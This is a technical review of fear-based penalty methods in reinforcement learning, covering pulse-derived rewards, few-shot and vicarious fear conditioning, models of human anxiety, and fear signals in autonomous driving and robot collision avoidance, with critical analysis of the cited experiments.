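The hand-written zone applies the full penalty above a fixed position such as 0.95. It separates the benefit of penalising the agent for nearing catastrophe from the quality of the learned scores, though it isn't realistic for complicated tasks, where nobody can write down the zone. If the hand-written zone works and intrinsic fear doesn't, the fear model needs improvement, but a better fear model won't help if neither beats the final penalty alone.

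Comparing full intrinsic fear with the final penalty alone would measure the fear model's contribution more cleanly than removing the final penalty and keeping only the fear score. With the fear score alone, a player in the danger zone could escape further penalties by falling, and the fall would carry no extra penalty. A bad result would therefore underestimate the fear model's contribution.

Every version should get the same number of tuning trials. For intrinsic fear, these could cover radii of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 and five weights spaced by factors of about three, which makes 25 settings. The versions with only a final penalty have no radius, so they could use their 25 trials to vary the penalty and learning rate. The experimenter should then train new agents from different random initialisations, since the best of 25 trials will have ranked first partly by luck. It would also be worth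 publishing the full grid of results for intrinsic fear, because a method that works only at one combination of radius and weight is of little use to someone who can't run a search to find it.

Training has to continue for many buffer lengths after the falls stop. With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, two million steps would replace its contents twenty times. An agent could count as having learned to avoid the cliff once it completes 100,000 steps without falling, because its ordinary buffer then contains no falls. Every later fall would count as a relapse. The results should list agents that never reach this point separately, because leaving them out would make an unreliable method look good.

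Running forty agents for each of the six versions, at two million steps per agent, would take 480 million steps. That is about three days on a single processor core at 2,000 steps per second, plus time for tuning. For each version, the experimenter should report how many agents relapsed, how many times they fell per million steps, and how much of the original reward they earned. Testing the agents with exploration switched off would show which falls came from the learned policy.

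The same comparison on Cart-Pole would show whether the results hold where recovery takes longer, as long as timeouts don't count as catastrophes. On Atari, the experimenter should choose the games in advance, confirm that each has a working catastrophe detector, and treat lost lives the same way for every agent. A fear model trained on shuffled labels would also be a useful control. It can't tell danger from safety, so with balanced batches it should give nearly every state a score of about 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, the agent's penalty would then be about 0.25 per step. If that agent also learned to cross the road in Freeway, the improvement wouldn't come from recognising danger.

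## Learning fear from body signals, other agents and few examples

An agent with intrinsic fear has to cause disasters before its fear model can learn what precedes them. On Adventure Seeker the agents fell up to 14 times, and even the better Cart-Pole agents had a few hundred catastrophes. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a real car can't crash a few hundred times during training.

Later researchers have tried three other sources for the warning signal: the pulse of human drivers, a few dozen staged examples, and the experience of another agent. In each case they trained the predictor first and kept it fixed while the agent learned, so it could warn the agent from the first episode. None of their papers cites Lipton and colleagues, and none tests whether an agent returns to a disaster it had learned to avoid. They instead examine how an agent can learn caution faster, and how it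 can learn caution when death brings no negative reward.

### A reward learned from drivers' pulses

When people are startled or afraid, their bodies divert blood from the extremities to the muscles and vital organs. Each heartbeat then sends a smaller pulse through the fingertips, which an optical sensor can measure. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used this response to train a reward for a simulated car. In one recording, a driver swerved to avoid an obstacle and hit a wall, and the pulse began to shrink before the collision. Near misses can produce the same response, so the method can learn from them as well as from crashes.

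Four licensed drivers each steered the car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes. McDuff and Kapoor rescaled the height of each driver's pulse to run from 0 to 1, then trained a network to predict it from the view through the windscreen. A prediction near 1 means calm and one near 0 means stress, the reverse of a fear score. The agent's reward is

$$\hat r = w\,r + (1-w)\,\tilde r$$

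where $r$ is the task reward, $\tilde r$ is the predicted pulse height and $w$ is the weight on the task. (The paper calls this weight λ, so a larger λ there means less fear, not more.)

It's unclear how well the network predicted the pulse. On the last quarter of each recording, which it hadn't trained on, its root-mean-square error was between 0.10 and 0.19. Random predictions had an error 0.21 higher on average, but they are a weak baseline. McDuff and Kapoor don't say how they drew them. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18 for the first driver, slightly lower than the network's 0.189. The accuracy of the first driver's network matters because they used it in the main experiments, although they report similar results with the others.

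In those experiments, a DQN chose steering angles in the same maze to keep its speed up, travel far from the start, or reach a goal, depending on the task. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −10. Averaged over ten training runs, the DQN learned all three tasks faster with a mixture of the two rewards than with either reward alone. The best weight varied between tasks, but values such as 0.25 worked well. With much lower weights, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

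McDuff and Kapoor measure caution by episode length, because collisions end episodes. Agents with the pulse reward generally had longer episodes earlier in training. On the distance task, average episode length didn't grow over training, which they attribute to the car driving faster as well as further.

Some of this improvement may have come from a bonus for staying alive. If we write $F = 1 - \tilde r$ for the corresponding fear score, the pulse term becomes

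$$(1-w)\,\tilde r = (1-w) - (1-w)F$$

which is a constant bonus minus a fear penalty. With $w = 0.25$, even a network that answered 0.5 everywhere would give the car 0.375 for each step without a crash. The bonus avoids the incentive to end an episode early that a large fear penalty can create. But without an agent that receives only a constant bonus, we can't tell how much the pulse predictions contributed.

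The closest thing to such a control is a comparison on the speed task, where McDuff and Kapoor replaced the pulse prediction with $1 - e^{-d}$, with $d$ the exact distance to the wall. This reward is also never negative, and the agent with the pulse network did better on both task reward and episode length. They suggest that the network responds to more than distance, such as the danger of turning fast in a tight space. That is possible, but the distance reward also levels off quickly, reaching 0.95 at 3 metres if $d$ is in metres. A reward that changed more gradually might have performed better.

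In another experiment they set $w = 1 - 1/N$ in episode $N$. The pulse supplied the whole reward in the first episode, a tenth of it in the tenth, and about 1% by episode 95. Episodes lasted longer than with a fixed weight of 0.25. Intrinsic fear uses the opposite schedule, phasing its penalty in because the fear model starts out untrained. A pretrained network can be most useful at the start, when the agent is still untrained. But fading out the signal leaves no extra protection if the agent forgets the danger a million steps later.

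### Fear from 38 examples

The pulse network in the main driving experiments was trained on about 22,000 video frames from one driver. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* uses only 38 short sequences of danger and 38 of safety. In its task, Sidewalk, the agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal in a simulated 3D scene, using only its own camera view. Leaving the pavement ends the episode with a reward of 0, the same as an ordinary step.

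Dying on Sidewalk ends the episode without a penalty, which the paper calls a non-descriptive terminal condition. A fall on Adventure Seeker carries no penalty either, but the player loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. An agent on Sidewalk that has never reached the goal expects no future reward, so it has nothing to lose by dying.

Each danger example shows the agent approaching the hazard over three actions, and each safe example shows three actions in some other direction. These examples train a *memory-augmented neural network*, which stores encoded experiences in a separate memory and consults them when it classifies new ones. While the agent is learning the task, the network does the following at each step:

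1. A recurrent network turns the latest three camera images into a single vector.
2. The network compares this vector with those in its memory and retrieves a weighted average, in which the most similar entries count most.
3. A final layer combines the new vector with the retrieved one and outputs the probability that the agent is approaching danger.
4. If the probability is above a *fear threshold*, the agent receives a penalty proportional to it. Otherwise there is no penalty.

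The sequence matters because one image of the pavement's edge doesn't show whether the agent is walking towards it. An earlier method by some of the same researchers used single images and had no threshold, so its fear penalty never switched off.

All the agents learned with PPO, with five runs of 1,000 episodes for each version. An episode could last at most 150 steps.

| Version | Average episode length | Average fear penalty per episode |
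|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 |
| Single images, no threshold | 60.8 | 29.6 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 6.2 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 3.6 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 9.5 |

At the two lower thresholds, fear extended the agent's survival by about 14 and 20 steps. But the average task reward was never above 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that could use a known good policy. These agents mostly survived longer, although the abstract says the agent can solve environments of this kind.

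The agents also still died often during training. Episodes lasted an average of 135.4 steps out of a possible 150, so at least 97 of every 1,000 must have ended early. The agents reached the goal so rarely that nearly all of these must have been deaths. The examples let the agent learn what danger looks like without dying, but it still died while learning how to avoid it, which would be a serious problem for the robots that the paper has in mind.

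*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* doesn't test whether agents that have stopped dying later start again. Its agents train with PPO, which has no replay buffer from which old deaths could disappear. The fixed memory would keep the danger examples however long the agent stayed safe, but the policy could still change, as a DQN's can under intrinsic fear.

### A low threshold and anxiety

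The paper compares its low-threshold agent to a person with generalised anxiety disorder. According to one theory, people with the disorder store irrelevant features of a threatening event along with the relevant ones, so harmless situations later remind them of it and they feel constantly at risk. At a threshold of 0.25, the agent likewise gets a penalty for sequences that only loosely resemble the danger examples, even when the predicted chance of danger is 30%. In one run, the agent moved to a place where the penalty was zero and avoided anything resembling danger.

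This is a reasonable analogy for the effect of a low threshold, but the results fit it only partly. If lower thresholds made agents more cautious, the agent with a threshold of 0.25 should have had the longest episodes. According to the paper's text, it generally did, but in the table the agent at 0.60 had longer episodes. The agent at 0.25 also reached the goal more consistently than the one at 0.60, which is hard to reconcile with extreme avoidance. The paper does not compare the agents' behaviour with human data, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

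### Learning from another agent's experience

A child can learn to fear a hot stove from a parent's reaction, without touching it. Psychologists call this *vicarious conditioning*. After developing the 38-example method, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues based their next paper, *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on this idea. The learner receives 26 sequences for each kind of behaviour. Each sequence contains three observations made by a demonstrator and a number for how good or bad the outcome was. The learner doesn't receive the demonstrator's actions, policy or reward function.

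As before, a memory network learns to recognise the demonstrated behaviour and then stays fixed. If $p_c$ is the probability that the agent's recent experience belongs to class $c$, $v_c$ is the value that the demonstrator communicated and $\theta$ is the threshold, the added reward is

$$r_{\text{vic}} = \sum_{c\,:\,p_c > \theta} v_c\,p_c$$

With $v_c = -1$ and $p_c = 0.8$, the agent loses 0.8 at a threshold of 0.60 and nothing at 0.95.

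The main change from the 2025 method is that $v_c$ can be positive, so an agent can learn to imitate good behaviour as well as avoid bad behaviour. The network is otherwise similar, and the 2025 paper had already described its examples as lessons from a parent. "Observing others" is also easier for the agent than for a child, because the agent receives images from the demonstrator's viewpoint and doesn't have to work out what the demonstrator sees.

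On Sidewalk, Sanchez and colleagues averaged the last 200 episodes of five runs. Episodes lasted 116.9 steps without fear and 142.2 with a fear threshold of 0.60, a statistically significant difference. They lasted 126.4 steps at a threshold of 0.25 and 133.8 at 0.95. The task reward again stayed near zero. A threshold of 0.60 was therefore best in both papers. However, five runs aren't enough to settle whether it is better than 0.25, because a rough test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.08 for its advantage.

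They attribute the weak result at 0.25 to the penalty activating too rarely. This can't be right as stated. Any probability above 0.60 is also above 0.25, so for the same experience, the lower threshold always gives at least as many penalties. If the agent at 0.25 received few penalties, either its policy must have kept it away from danger or its network must have given lower probabilities.

The second task was CarRacing, a driving game seen from above. Sanchez and colleagues changed it so that touching the grass ended the episode without a penalty. Negative examples showed the car turning towards the grass, and positive ones showed it in the middle of the road. The ranges below cover three thresholds, from 0.20 to 0.90.

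| Added reward | Episode length | Task reward | Total added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 4.66 | 0 |
| Positive examples | 81.3 to 88.5 | 1.36 to 2.05 | 38.9 to 46.5 |
| Negative examples | 18.4 to 24.8 | 1.92 to 2.83 | −5.6 to −3.2 |
| Both | 57.5 to 78.7 | 1.09 to 1.82 | 21.2 to 46.4 |

Fear alone made the car crash sooner. Sanchez and colleagues say this was to be expected, since avoidance doesn't suit a task that requires staying on the road. But staying on the road means avoiding the grass, so a useful fear signal should have helped.

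The totals suggest instead that the agent had an incentive to crash early. At every threshold, the fear penalties were larger than the task reward, so the agent's net reward was negative for the time it survived, and crashing stopped further losses. An untrained fear model or an excessive penalty weight can create this incentive, but here it appeared even though the network had been trained in advance and classified its examples with over 90% accuracy.

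The positive examples had the opposite effect. At a threshold of 0.90, the agent gained about 0.53 per step from the added reward and only 0.015 from the task. It survived almost three times as long as the agent without added reward, but its task reward was less than a third as large. Sanchez and colleagues attribute this to careful driving in the middle of the road. The car may also have been driving very slowly, since it gained far more from each extra step in the right place than from making progress. As with the pulse reward, comparing this agent with one given a constant survival bonus would help separate the effect of the examples from the effect of rewarding survival.

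Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their memory mechanism can't unlearn anything. The penalty for a remembered danger stays the same even if the agent's own experience contradicts it. This could help prevent forgetting, because long safe periods can't erode the fear. But it also makes false alarms permanent, whereas intrinsic fear's model can correct them if the agent happens to revisit the states that triggered them. The experiments don't show which effect matters more, because they include neither a long safe period nor a change in what is dangerous.

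### Fear as a separate system in people and animals

Neuroscientists use similar models to explain fear in people and animals, and they first need a measure of danger. Economists often measure risk by the variance of the outcome, but Mahajan (2025) points out in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* that this treats unexpectedly good outcomes as being just as undesirable as unexpectedly bad ones. A fear score is closer to what insurers call the probability of ruin, the chance that losses will bankrupt a firm. Both concern the chance of reaching a particular bad state, however much the other outcomes vary.

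One explanation of anxiety that Mahajan reviews, by Zorowitz and colleagues, assumes that anxious people expect to act badly in future. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state by its best action. The pessimistic version uses

$$(1-\beta)\max_a Q(s,a) + \beta \min_a Q(s,a)$$

so a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the worst action. At the top of the eleven-position hill, the best action is worth 9.47 and the worst is worth 0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the value used for the next update falls to about 7.6, and the reduction then spreads down the hill to places far from the edge. This gives a more specific account of excessive fear than a low threshold does. The person may recognise the danger correctly but doubt their own ability to avoid it.

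Mahajan's model has two learners. One learns the value of each action from rewards and punishments, as Q-learning does. The other learns only how much punishment to expect in each state, and uses this to favour withdrawal. This second learner is *Pavlovian*, meaning it triggers a built-in response instead of working out which action is best. A weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 sets its influence. Suppose approaching is worth 1.0, withdrawing is worth 0.6 and the expected punishment is 0.5. With $\omega = 0.5$, approaching scores $0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.5$ and withdrawing scores $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, so the agent is more likely to withdraw than approach.

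Fear directly affects which action Mahajan's agent chooses, whereas in intrinsic fear it affects only the training targets. Mahajan's agent can therefore turn back at once if it still remembers the punishment.

Mahajan tested the model in small grid worlds with painful squares between the start and the goal. With $\omega$ fixed at 0.5, the agent accumulated less pain than at 0.1 but took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures. A flexible version sets $\omega$ in proportion to a running average of the agent's recent prediction errors, up to a maximum of 1, so the agent is most cautious when those errors are large. In the main grid world, this version was almost as safe as the agent fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

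The thesis comes closest to the original problem when it describes the Pavlovian system as an "un-erasable" memory of punishment. Here that means a large reward can't cancel the memory of pain. In one maze, for example, the fearful agent tended to settle for a reward of 0.1 rather than cross painful squares to reach a reward of 1. Mahajan's simulations don't test whether the memory would survive a long period without punishment.

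The flexible weight might make such relapses harder to prevent. After a long safe period, an agent makes few prediction errors, so its fear has little influence when a DQN agent would be most likely to have forgotten the danger. In the main grid world, $\omega$ never fell below about 0.42, but only because random moves kept surprising the agent, so it would fall further in a more predictable world.

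Mahajan also tested whether people weight fear flexibly. In a virtual-reality experiment, also published as *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, 28 volunteers chose whether to touch or withdraw from jellyfish of four colours, and a wrong choice often brought an electric shock. For two of the colours, either choice brought a shock half the time during the first 120 trials. During the next 120, the right choice avoided the shock 80% of the time. Simple measures of the volunteers' choices and reaction times showed no significant effect, but a model in which the influence of fear changed with uncertainty fitted the data better than one in which it stayed fixed. Because uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, the better fit could also reflect growing practice. Mahajan notes that a stricter test would make some colours less predictable in the second half.

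## Applying fear penalties to driving and robots

Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear only on games and toy tasks, where the agent picks from a short list of actions and can fail any number of times. A DQN computes a separate Q-value for each action, which is possible when the choice is between left and right but not when a car can turn its wheels to any angle. Agents with continuous actions therefore usually have two networks. The *actor* outputs an action, such as a steering angle, and the *critic* estimates that action's Q-value. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated Q-values. A fear penalty can lower the critic's estimates, as it lowers a DQN's Q-values, or it can be applied directly to the actor.

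Collecting examples of disasters is harder on real machines. Developers can collect crashes in a simulator, let a person or another controller take over before a crash, or train the fear model on a more common event, such as coming too close to an obstacle.

In driving, danger also depends on things outside the agent's control. In Adventure Seeker, position 0.96 is always the same distance from the edge, but a car at a junction may face the same gap in traffic twice and have the approaching driver brake the first time and accelerate the second. A car with a blocked sensor may also fail to detect a pedestrian. Several driving systems therefore compute fear from predictions of what will happen, and treat uncertainty about those predictions as a danger.

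### Fear from predictions

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, modelled their method on the amygdala, a part of the brain that triggers defensive responses to threats. NTU (2024), the team's university in Singapore, describes their fear signal as a combination of anticipated harm and uncertainty. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, explain that the driving agent maximises its reward while keeping its total fear within a limit, and a second agent disturbs it to raise that fear as much as possible.

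He and colleagues report that their agent had fewer safety violations than other learning agents and performed comparably to 30 certified human drivers. According to NTU, the agent was better than the human drivers at avoiding a collision when another vehicle suddenly cut into its lane. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's summary mentions tests on real roads.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, developed a related method called SAGE, for agents that can already drive but have to adapt to new conditions. It computes fear with a *world model*, a set of networks that predict the next state and the safety cost of taking a given action in the current state. Each network also outputs a standard deviation for its predictions. Averaging over the networks gives $\hat c$, the predicted probability of a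 safety violation such as a collision, and $\hat\sigma$, the uncertainty, rescaled to a similar range. Fear is

$$F = \beta \hat c + (1-\beta)\hat\sigma$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.7 and the predicted probability of a collision is 0.1. If the uncertainty is 0.1, as it might be on a familiar road, fear is 0.10. If the uncertainty is 0.5, fear is 0.22.

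The world model can also look several steps ahead by taking its own predictions as inputs. The number of steps then serves as the danger radius.

The uncertainty term should be high where the agent lacks experience, but an average standard deviation doesn't measure that directly. Suppose five networks predict that the gap to the next car will be 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Such wide disagreement suggests the situation is unfamiliar, yet the average standard deviation is only 0.5. The spread of the five predictions would be a better measure.

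SAGE also hands control to an expert for a short time when fear exceeds a threshold. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The agent then learns to imitate the expert's actions, especially those that the critic rates above the agent's own. SAGE uses *curiosity*, which here means the error in the world model's latest prediction, to lower the threshold rather than as a reward bonus. The expert therefore takes over sooner in situations that the world model predicts badly.

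The design is weaker than intrinsic fear in one respect. The world model trains on the same buffer of real transitions as the critics, and Hu and colleagues describe no separate store for violations. During a long safe period, violations become a shrinking share of the world model's training data, a problem that intrinsic fear's danger buffer prevents.

### A limit on average fear

Lipton and colleagues chose a penalty weight $\lambda$ in advance. Hu and colleagues instead choose a limit $F_0$ on the agent's average fear:

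$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[F_t] \le F_0$$

Training still subtracts $\lambda F$, but $\lambda$ now changes with the agent's behaviour. With a step size $\alpha$ and an average fear of $\bar F$ in the current batch, a simple form of the rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\bar F - F_0)\bigr)$$

Suppose the limit is 0.10, the step size is 5 and the weight starts at 1.

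| Update | Average fear | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.22 | +0.60 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 0.15 | +0.25 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 2.65 |
| 6 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 2.40 |

The weight keeps rising through the third update, even though fear is already falling, because fear is still above the limit. The weight therefore peaks when fear reaches the limit, and the agent may become more cautious than necessary before the weight comes down.

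A limit on fear is easier to reuse across tasks than a fixed weight. A fixed weight has to change with the scale of the rewards, but the limit can stay at 0.10 because the rule adjusts the weight automatically. With a fixed weight, the designer can bound the lost reward in advance, but not the remaining fear. A limit bounds the fear if training satisfies it, but the agent may give up any amount of reward to do so.

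The designer still has to choose the limit, and Hu and colleagues give no value for it when describing their experiments. If the limit is too low, no policy can satisfy it. Suppose the most careful driving possible has an average fear of 0.06 and the limit is 0.02. With a step size of 5, the weight rises by at least 0.2 at every update and reaches 200 within 1,000 updates, by which time the task reward hardly matters. This could easily happen on an unfamiliar road, where the uncertainty term stays high however carefully the car drives. A sensible start would be to measure the average fear of the best available policy and set the limit slightly above it.

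A limit on the average fear score can also allow short periods of great danger. On a trip of 600 steps, a limit of 0.10 allows a score of 1 on 60 steps if the score is 0 on the rest.

The adjustable weight has a more serious drawback if the agent's policy drifts back towards danger. If average fear stays at 0.05 after the sixth update in the table, the weight reaches 0 ten updates later. The agent then has no fear penalty, whereas a fixed weight would still apply in full. The weight may also recover slowly, because SAGE averages fear over states from the replay buffer, where a few new dangerous states make little difference among many old safe ones. The expert takeovers don't depend on the weight, so they would still offer some protection.

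### The value update and the target for a violation

SAGE trains its critics towards the target

$$y = \begin{cases} -c^* & \text{if a safety violation occurs} \\ r + \gamma\bigl[Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s',a')\bigr] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a'$ is the actor's choice in the next state and $Q$ is the lowest estimate from several critics. The actor's own training minimises $\lambda F - Q$ for the current action, so fear can steer it away from an action before the critics have learned how bad that action is. In intrinsic fear, the penalty has to pass through the Q-values first.

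Hu and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, adding the penalty doesn't stop the value update from settling. Take two different sets of Q-values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and update both. The reward and the fear penalty are the same in both updates, so they cancel when one result is subtracted from the other, leaving

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_1(s',a') - Q_2(s',a')\bigr]$$

Each update therefore shrinks the largest difference between the two sets to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a difference of 40 falls to at most 36, then 32.4, and is below 5 after 20 updates. An update that shrinks differences in this way is called a *contraction*, and repeating it brings any two starting points to the same values.

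The argument assumes that rewards and fear are bounded, that updates are exact, and that the policy, the weight and the fear scores stay fixed. In training, the policy, weight and scores all change, and updates to a neural network aren't guaranteed to be exact. The result shows that the penalised values are well defined, but not that the agent will find a safe policy or keep it.

The size of the target for a violation, $c^*$, comes from a separate argument. Like Thomas and colleagues, Hu and colleagues assume that once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within $H$ steps. They want every path to a violation to be worth less than every safe one, and set

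$$c^* = \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H(1-\gamma)} + \frac{\lambda}{\gamma^H} - \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $H = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, this gives a crash penalty of about 12.8. A car on its way to a crash can collect at most 9.6 points, and the crash takes away 11.6 after discounting, for a total of −2. The derivation gives the same value to the worst safe drive, which earns nothing and loses the fear penalty of 2.

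However, the derivation subtracts the fear penalty once per drive, while the value update subtracts it at every step. A safe drive with a fear score of 1 throughout would therefore lose 198 points, making the crash much better. Preventing this would require a $c^*$ of about 230. The mistake may rarely matter in practice. A car that earns 0.5 per step with a constant fear score of 0.1 has a value of about 30, so driving on is still better than crashing. But the formula doesn't guarantee that crashing is worse, and the gap widens as $\lambda$ grows.

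### Tests on simulated roads and a real robot

Hu and colleagues ran three experiments in simulation and one on a real robot. In the first, the agent controlled a car's acceleration on a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway merge. After 1,000 episodes, they moved it to a second route for another 500, with a different layout and new vehicles such as fire engines. They compared SAGE with He and colleagues' method and with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm SAGE builds on. After the switch, the other two succeeded clearly less often and had more collisions and red-light violations. SAGE's performance dropped less and recovered faster. Its average fear and the number of expert takeovers rose straight after the switch and then declined.

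Unlike the other agents, SAGE had help on the second route from an expert policy that had already trained there. The agent also never returned to the first route, so the experiment can't show whether it had forgotten how to drive it.

The second experiment used 500 short scenes of recorded traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Hu and colleagues trained on 400 of them and tested on the other 100. In the adversarial versions, they altered the movements of surrounding vehicles to produce more dangerous situations, such as sudden cut-ins. The results on the test scenes, averaged over five random seeds, were as follows:

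| Method | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic | Success, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| He and colleagues | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAGE drove only about 5% slower than SAC, so lower speed probably explains little of the improvement. SAGE still crashed in roughly one in eight adversarial scenes.

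In the third experiment, a pedestrian stepped out from in front of a parked truck that had hidden them from the car. The agent chose from nine actions, and SAGE was compared with a DQN variant. The DQN variant's reward sometimes improved, but it kept hitting the pedestrian even after long training. This looks like the failure that intrinsic fear is meant to prevent, although the DQN variant may never have learned a reliable response. SAGE learned to respond more safely, with help from an expert trained on human demonstrations and corrections.

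The field tests used a small wheeled robot indoors. It had to pass through a narrow gap, go round a barrier, and avoid a moving obstacle in two different patterns. Each method had 20 attempts at each task.

| Method | Successes, fixed obstacles | Successes, moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| HG-DAgger, which imitates an expert's corrections | 37 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Multi-Hug RL, which learns with human interventions | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
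| TEB, a conventional path planner | 40 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| SAC | 25 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

This is good evidence that the whole system works on a physical machine. In one task, the expert usually stopped abruptly when the obstacle cut in, while the agent eventually learned to pass behind it. But the robot moved at less than half a metre per second along paths of about six to eight metres, which is very different from driving a car in traffic. Even with eighty successes in a row, the true failure rate could be almost 4%.

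The robot could learn fear without crashing because its safety cost depended on the distance to the nearest obstacle in front of it. The cost was 0 at a metre or more, 0.5 at 75 centimetres and 1 at 50 centimetres or less. This removes the need to collect examples of crashes, but only because the designers defined the danger zone themselves, which intrinsic fear is supposed to make unnecessary. A distance-based cost is also high in a narrow gap that the robot can pass through safely.

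None of the four experiments compares SAGE with a version that has only the expert takeovers or only the fear penalty. HG-DAgger, which has no fear penalty, succeeded in 70 of the 80 field trials, against 47 for SAC, so expert guidance may account for much of SAGE's advantage. The field tests didn't include He and colleagues' method, so they can't show whether one kind of fear signal is better than another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sensor faults or very unusual scenes could distort the fear score, making the expert take over too late or unnecessarily.

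### What happens without the fear cost

Rong and colleagues did test their driving agent with and without its fear cost. Brain-SAD computes fear from predicted collisions and uncertainty, much as SAGE does, and uses it to choose between two policies. When fear is low, a long-term policy maximises reward while keeping a fear cost below a limit, again with an adjustable weight. When fear is high, a short-term policy corrects the action directly, such as by braking harder.

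With only the long-term policy, the agent got through a simulated junction without a collision in 97.3% of episodes, compared with 93.6% without the fear cost. Over three rounds of 150 episodes, that is about 12 failures compared with 29. The gap was smaller at a simpler junction, with about 10 failures compared with 15.

The fear cost therefore seems to help, but the comparison doesn't show that predicting danger causes the improvement. The cost also included an ordinary estimate of future safety costs, and Rong and colleagues removed both parts together. They ran all their tests in a traffic simulator.

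### Collision penalties for mobile robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with anticipatory reward in LSTM for Collision Avoidance* (Poulet, Guinand and Guérin, 2025) comes closer to the original method, because it adds a penalty based on a prediction to the target of a DQN. Two simulated robots moved around a square 2.5 metres wide, choosing a turning speed once a second. A recurrent network, trained beforehand on recorded movements, predicted where both robots would be next. The target fell by 0.2 if the predicted distance between them was below 0.225 and rose by 0.2 if it was above 0.45. Because the network learned from the robots' positions, it needed no examples of collisions.

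Over the last 60,000 of 100,000 steps, the robots collided 204 times without the prediction. With it, they collided 167 times when distance was measured along the two axes of the square. Two runs with the squared straight-line distance had 91 and 85 collisions. Poulet and colleagues attribute this further improvement to a smoother measure of distance, but a wider danger zone could also explain it. If the thresholds stayed the same, a squared distance of 0.225 is 0.47 metres, about twice the original distance, so the penalty would have started much earlier. Each version was run only once or twice, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Tests on real robots were still to come.

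Earlier work on learned collision warnings for robots, from 2018, was modelled on pain instead of fear. It trained a recurrent network to anticipate collisions from visual cues and the robot's internal sensors. The aim was for robots to generate their own reward signals and learn from them to avoid damage, and the test was a form of robot dodgeball.

An agent can also receive a prediction of danger as an input, rather than as a penalty on its reward. In *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025) let an agent explore simulated rooms for a million episodes without penalising collisions, while a second network learned to predict them. For the next two million episodes, they gave the policy these predictions and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each actual collision. Prediction errors therefore don't distort the reward,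 and the policy can learn to ignore false alarms.

With one navigation model, the share of searches that found the target without a collision rose from 60.0% to 65.3%. A collision penalty alone raised it to 61.2%, but that penalty was 0.1 instead of 0.5, so its smaller size may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues also report real-world experiments that support the method.

*“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combined fear and curiosity on ground vehicles before SAGE, and reported higher success rates in simulation and real-world tests. The method also adjusts how often the agent trains on a stored experience according to how threatening and unfamiliar it is. If this makes the agent train on threatening experiences more often, it could counteract forgetting.

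### A related penalty for language-model agents

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a penalty for language-model agents, which act by writing commands and reading the results. The penalty resembles intrinsic fear in form, but follows a fixed rule instead of a learned danger score. The agent loses a set amount whenever a command returns an observation it has already seen in the same episode.

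The rule can teach an agent to check whether an action is possible before trying it. Suppose every impossible command returns the message "Nothing happens". An agent that tries to open a locked door sees this message for the first time and receives no penalty. If it then tries to pick up an object that isn't there, it gets the same message and is penalised, even though the command was different. The paper assumes that failed commands leave the world unchanged, so the agent loses no information by avoiding them.

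This penalty discourages wasted steps but not dangerous ones. A command that deletes the wrong files carries no penalty, because it succeeds and usually returns something new. To discourage such deletions, a fear model would have to learn from earlier ones which situations tend to lead to them.
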